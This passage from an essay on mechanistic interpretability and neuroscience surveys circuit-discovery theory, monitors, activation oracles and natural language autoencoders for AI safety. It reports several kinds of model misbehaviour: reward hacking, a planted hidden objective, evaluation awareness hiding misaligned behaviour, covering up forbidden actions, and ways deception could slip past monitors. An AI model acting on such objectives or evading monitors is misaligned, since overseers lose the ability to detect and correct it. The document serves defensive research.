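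Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this problem. In one version, the task is to find a set of neurons in a multilayer perceptron, no larger than a given size, that produces the network's output on a given input by itself.

Trying every set of neurons is impossible. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and there are roughly 10⁷⁵⁷ ways to choose 200 of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, which means that a method that always solved it quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which no quick method is known. The problem is still hard when the network is shallow. In general, it is also hard to find a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed multiple, of the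 smallest. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already proved that explaining cognition through circuits would be hard even without the practical obstacles that neuroscientists face.

These worst-case theorems show that any method will be slow or wrong on some networks, but not that the networks people train are among them. Engineers routinely solve very large scheduling and chip-checking problems that are NP-hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case matters because researchers know little about which networks they will face, and they see the disagreements between existing circuit-finding methods as a sign that the difficulty is real. Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement is evidence on the other side, because it is useful even though nobody has shown that 200 is the minimum.

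Adolfi and colleagues also identified an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break the circuit, though it may also contain useless neurons. A researcher can find one by putting the neurons in any order and testing whether the first half reproduces the behaviour, then testing fewer neurons if it does and more if it doesn't. For 459,000 neurons, about 19 tests are enough to find a point where adding one more neuron makes the circuit work.

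*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) sets out stricter versions of the same idea, using a toy network with six parts. The inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and the parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ ⊕ x₂. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, so two identical terms cancel. The network's output is the exclusive-or of all six parts, which always equals x₂.

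| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | Part 1 |

Parts 1, 2 and 3 all seem necessary if a researcher removes them one at a time, but removing parts 2 and 3 together does no harm. The circuits in the last two rows share no parts. One uses part 1, which copies x₂, and the other uses parts 2 and 4, which compute x₂ by combining x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂. Both circuits match the network on every input, so a perfect match doesn't single out either one as the explanation.

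Hadad and colleagues also dealt with circuits that match a network only on the inputs someone tested. On several vision models, they used software that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input, while theirs provably matched it throughout the region. Their method takes more computing time, because ensuring that every part of a circuit is necessary can need a number of proofs that grows with the square of the network's size. For a network with as many parts as Llama has neurons, that is about 200 billion proofs.

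### Weather and molecules

Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop representation engineering, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability studies networks at the wrong scale. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that the useful regularities in a complex system belong to the whole and depend on interactions that disappear when the system is taken apart. They doubted that anyone could reduce a model of perhaps a terabyte to an explanation a person could grasp. They also pointed to years of promising methods that had led to few practical results, and recommended studying representations from the top down.

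Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanations don't have to be about the smallest parts. A biologist can explain an ecosystem, an organ or a cell by its mechanism, and none of these explanations is more real than the others. Weather forecasters, for example, ignore molecules, but their computers still calculate how neighbouring blocks of air push on each other. This argument weakens the charge of reductionism, but it doesn't show that language models have a good intermediate level of explanation, and the record of disappointing results remains a fair criticism.

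Some evidence suggests that a description of a network's algorithm can stay correct after a list of its parts has gone out of date. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the parts that carried it out changed. Similarly, an article in The Transmitter reports that researchers can recover the same collective patterns of brain activity from completely different subsets of neurons, and that those patterns are alike across individuals.

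### One claim and six questions

Several groups have tried to turn this dispute into working rules. In 2024 Martina Vilas and three co-workers, including Adolfi, proposed explaining AI systems the way cognitive neuroscientists try to explain the brain, by linking behaviour, algorithm and implementation and testing each explanation with complementary methods. Zhonghao He and colleagues sort the methods of both fields by Marr's levels, using behavioural tests to study the problem a system solves, comparisons of representations to study its algorithm, and work on connections and single units to study its implementation.

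There is less agreement about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They want explanations to be causal, open to refutation, and about things that really exist in the model. Williams and colleagues are wary of assuming "One True Decomposition", and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On their view, it isn't necessarily a failure when a larger SAE splits features more finely. They still need to explain when a decomposition is wrong, and the toy network above shows that matching the output isn't enough to establish that one is right.

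The principles Hu and colleagues published in November 2026 are the most practical of these proposals. They amount to six questions to ask of any claim about a mechanism, such as that Llama computes dates by moving around its circle of months.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How far does the result depend on the measurement? | Researchers found such circles by grouping SAE entries with similar directions, a search that favours some shapes over others |
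| Is this the right thing to study? | The circle describes the month in the question well, but 28 neurons describe the addition better |
| Does the model use the information? | Yes, in Llama, where moving a month around the circle changes the answer. GPT-2 has the circle too, but usually answers wrongly |
| What does this part do? | It supplies the starting month. Activations copied from "6+8=" make the model answer "February", so the addition doesn't depend on rotating through months |
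| How do the parts fit together? | The model reads the month, adds, then converts the sum. It sometimes reaches a sum of 30 and fails to convert it |
| What stays the same elsewhere? | The same neurons add weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Repeating the swap in Mistral 7B would test another model |

The claim passes the third question but fails the fourth. A team that stopped after showing that the circle affects the answer would have accepted the wrong algorithm, despite having good causal evidence.

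The principles don't set a standard for how much evidence is enough at each step. Hu and colleagues describe the process as recursive, so the answer to the last question may give researchers a reason to change what they study, and they can return to the first question indefinitely.

### Reducing a nerve cell to three features

Some neuroscientists ask how little they need to know to predict a system's output. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior asked this about a detailed simulation of cells in a rat's cortex. Each simulated cell had thousands of inputs and many other biological settings. The group studied only the response to a passive touch on a whisker in an anaesthetised rat.

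They grouped the synapses by how recently they had been active, how far they were from the cell body, and whether they excited or inhibited the cell. An algorithm then found the weights that best predicted whether the cell would spike:

drive = Σ (location weight × timing weight) − penalty for a recent spike

An excitatory synapse with a location weight of 0.8 and a timing weight of 0.5 contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the cell's drive. If an inhibitory synapse contributes −0.3 and the cell has just fired, which subtracts a penalty of 0.2, the total drive is −0.1 and a spike is unlikely. This short formula predicted the simulated cell's spikes with 97% accuracy. It also worked for seven cells with very different shapes and electrical properties, with only the weights changing. In Marr's terms, the seven cells were different implementations of one computation.

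The group gave up generality to get this result. When a rat moves its whiskers itself, the formula needs more features. One member of the group has suggested doing the same for language models, by choosing a situation that matters for safety and finding the fewest features that predict the model's output there. It is hard to know which features to try. Synapses could be grouped in fairly obvious ways, by position and time of activity, but a prompt has no such short list of properties. A formula that relates prompts to outputs also describes behaviour, and it could fail as soon as the situation changes.

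### Whether prediction explains anything

Neuroscientists are now having this argument about much larger models. Mesa (2026), in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on recordings of neural activity. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink all released or started building one in 2026. On 11 November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

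The case for including the body is that it shapes what the brain does. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* emphasises feedback and the mechanics of the body. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly supports this, since it rarely found an odour source without sensory feedback.

On prediction, Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, asked the same question a year earlier. A model can predict well for uninteresting reasons, and Mesgarani (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, measured how often this happens with speech. People listened to a podcast while electrodes recorded from inside their skulls. The study predicted the recordings from three AI speech models, from simple features such as sound frequencies, phonemes and grammar, and from both together. The overlap is

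shared = R²(speech model) + R²(simple features) − R²(both)

where R² is the fraction of the variation in the recordings that a prediction explains. If the three values were 0.30, 0.25 and 0.33, the shared part would be 0.22, or nearly three quarters of what the speech model explained. In the actual recordings, simple features accounted for most of the speech models' success. The rest included some information about meaning, which increased with the models' size and the amount of context they received.

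Models can also make equal predictions through different mechanisms, as the Kempner Institute's tests of neural control in monkeys showed. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) concludes that neuroscientists should treat AI models like laboratory animals, which they can alter and experiment on, rather than as finished theories. Her reason is that nobody built these systems to explain the brain.

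*A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats* (Lowet, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) is a strong argument that prediction can lead to an explanation. The team trained a transformer on bats' flight paths and on recordings from the hippocampus, a region involved in navigation. The model predicted both accurately, but that alone explained nothing. The team then examined its internal representations and found that it represented different routes between the same two places similarly, a pattern that hadn't been apparent from the bats' physical positions. They went back to the recordings and found the same pattern there. Neurons fired at corresponding stages of the different routes and in the same relative order.

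## What the exchange means for safety work on large models

How much of a language model people need to understand depends on their aim. Safety researchers have pursued at least three: certifying that a model is safe, explaining one bad behaviour, and running a monitor that flags trouble. Different criticisms from neuroscience apply to each.

### Certifying, explaining and monitoring

To certify a model as safe, a researcher would need a complete account of its mechanisms, since a dangerous one might be in any part left unexplained. When Anthropic introduced its first large dictionary in October 2023, it wrote that neural networks are hard to certify as truly safe because people don't understand how they work, and that neuroscientists face a similar problem with human behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that trained networks have short descriptions is most damaging to this goal, although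 a single safety property might be easier to establish than a full description. The chip study adds the worry that plausible results can be wrong without anyone noticing.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer expects guarantees of this kind. In the podcast interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that models are too messy for anyone to understand enough of them. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised this as meaning that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

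Explaining one bad behaviour takes much less. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model with a hidden defect and gave it, along with some of its training data, to four other teams, who had to find the root cause of its odd behaviour. The model added chocolate to recipes, for example, because it had learned to do whatever it expected the reward model (the program that scores answers during training) to favour. A researcher who found the neurons for chocolate and stopped there would have repeated the mistake of the "Donkey Kong transistors". Krakauer's advice to describe a behaviour properly before looking at the parts is most useful for explaining a single behaviour like this.

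A monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour it is meant to detect. Elazar and colleagues showed that a probe can recover information that BERT doesn't use, which is a serious objection to explaining a model with probes but matters less for monitoring. Sharkey and colleagues' concern is more relevant to monitors: probes detect correlations, which may not hold in new conditions. For example, some image classifiers recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a cue that is missing when no one is holding the fish.

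Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes one such monitor. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating at a task instead of doing it. The Goodfire team found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect that signal while a model runs.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Neuroscientists can already decode brain activity without a full account of the system that produces it. In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record from a person's or animal's brain, and an algorithm turns the activity into text or movement. In 2002 Andrew Schwartz's group used a method related to Georgopoulos's population vector to let monkeys steer a cursor in three dimensions. In 2021 Francis Willett's group asked a man paralysed from the neck down to try to write letters by hand, and a recurrent network converted the activity of his motor cortex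 into text at 90 characters a minute, with about 94% accuracy. Physiologists still disagree about whether the motor cortex represents directions of movement or generates patterns for the muscles, but the decoder doesn't depend on the answer.

Brain-computer interfaces have advantages over safety monitors for AI models. During calibration, the experimenter tells the user what to write, so the training labels are right. The user wants the decoder to work and can see its mistakes. When the signals drift, the team calibrates again. A researcher who monitors a model for deception can't be sure which answers were deceptive, and may not find out when the monitor misses one. If developers also train the model to avoid setting off the monitor, they may teach it to deceive in ways the monitor can't detect.

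### Two laboratories change course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that can stand in for it. They recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

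The main example given by DeepMind's team comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. DeepMind's team emphasises that this worked without anyone deeply understanding what was happening inside the model.

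Some of the 8% could be a side effect of the steering. In a similar case from neuroscience, stimulating a rat's motor cortex disrupted a skill that didn't need that area. Nanda and colleagues say ruling out side effects is a core difficulty of this kind of work.

They give several reasons for the change:

- Models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as hints of scheming, which earlier models didn't.
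- Existing methods struggle with long written reasoning and with agents that use tools.
- Sparse dictionaries leave an approximation error that shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret.
- The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five.

They also regret spending much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores, since nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more from tests on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. They still regard full reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

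Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of models by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at several levels of abstraction.

Safety work needs interpretability partly because researchers are losing an easier source of evidence. They can often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to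 cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what drove those decisions.

Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already bases production monitors on these translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Neither laboratory lists a finding from neuroscience among these reasons, though some of the reasons are familiar from brain research. Otchy and colleagues had shown in finches how a system's recovery can mislead a researcher who removes a part, and Marr had proposed describing a system at several levels. Anthropic does borrow ideas about the mind elsewhere. Its paper "A global workspace in language models" shares its name with a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available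 to many specialised processes. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs, comes from that paper.

### Putting activations into words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher can ask, for example, whether the model is aware of being tested. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a training set of about a million examples. In around 600,000 of them, the oracle has to give the words before or after a position in a document. In 300,000, it has to give the contents of a system prompt (a developer's instructions to the model), and another 60,000 are question-answer pairs.

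This training makes it unclear where an oracle's answers come from. An oracle may use the activation to guess the surrounding text and then answer as any reader of that text could, or it may answer from its own general knowledge. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles couldn't say what was confusing a model given a logic puzzle with key information missing. On topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. Oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting subtle steering before it affected the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training data to discourage guessing from the text, and reports answers that are modestly more accurate and less vague.

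Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, except that a written description takes the place of the list of dictionary entries. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, h, and writes a description of it.
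2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector, h′.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between h and h′.

The team scores the result as

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

If the reconstruction has an error of 0.3 and the average guess has an error of 1, the score is 0.7. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

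This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments, some NLAs reconstructed activations better and better while their descriptions became garbled. The team therefore starts by training both parts on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations kept mentioning that the user was really a Russian speaker, long before the answer began. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They could also edit a description, turn it back into a vector, and steer the model with the difference. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished couplet changed the rhyme about half the time.

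According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Nobody can check a model's suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect it. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the figures, and more realistic prompts tended to lower them. The figures are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how sure the model was that it was being tested.

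Automated auditors also attempted the hidden-objective task without the training data that had caused the problem. Auditors with an NLA found the root cause in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The result depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

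Anthropic's most important warning about NLAs is that their descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic points out that anyone can check a claim about the text, but not a claim about the model's reasoning. NLAs also generate hundreds of tokens per activation, which takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring.

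*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows why a good reconstruction doesn't establish that a description is true. It started NLAs for a small Qwen model on implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. These NLAs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, though 99.3% of their statements were implausible. Anthropic's NLAs start from sensible summaries, so the result doesn't imply that most of their claims are false. But evidence for any claim has to come from something other than reconstruction, as it did when the team found the faulty training examples.

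### Neurons as safety tools

Using a model's own neurons takes less compute because they need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of what each neuron writes to the residual stream. They then compared these neurons with established tools on open models.

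| Task | Result for neurons |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering behaviour | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing a model after further training | Helped find hidden behaviours |

A developer who already has labelled examples should therefore usually train a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when nobody has collected examples yet, which is likely for a new kind of misbehaviour.

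Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A lower score on a test of hazardous knowledge doesn't show that the ability is gone, just as a deficit after a lesion doesn't.

### The case for continuing

The strongest argument for full reverse engineering is that a monitor may fail on behaviour it was not tuned for. DeepMind's probe for harmful requests worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but it would not help against a model that covers up its own mistakes. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would score very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy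 tasks. *Balancing rigor and utility* objects that this does not explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability by task scores rewards whatever beats simple baselines, whether or not it produces understanding. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected more broadly that people can rarely predict how a major scientific discovery will pay off. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work with a ten-year plan. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

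Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that researchers might succeed at interpretability before AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Cammarata thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be much better than researchers feared. If so, full reverse engineering would take less effort than DeepMind's team assumed in 2025, though the objections to Cammarata's essay still apply.

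Unforeseen behaviour can be dangerous, which is also a reason to develop tools that search without a specific question. These tools don't require a complete account of the model. For example, an NLA's output suggested that Claude took an English-speaking user for a Russian, which nobody had thought to check, and the training data confirmed it.

Researchers can measure how well interpretability tools detect unforeseen behaviours by running blind tests, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and does not tell the people who build or use the tool what it is. This follows Jonas and Kording's advice to test methods on systems with a known design. However, a tool that passes could still miss behaviours that arise by accident, which may be harder to find than planted ones.
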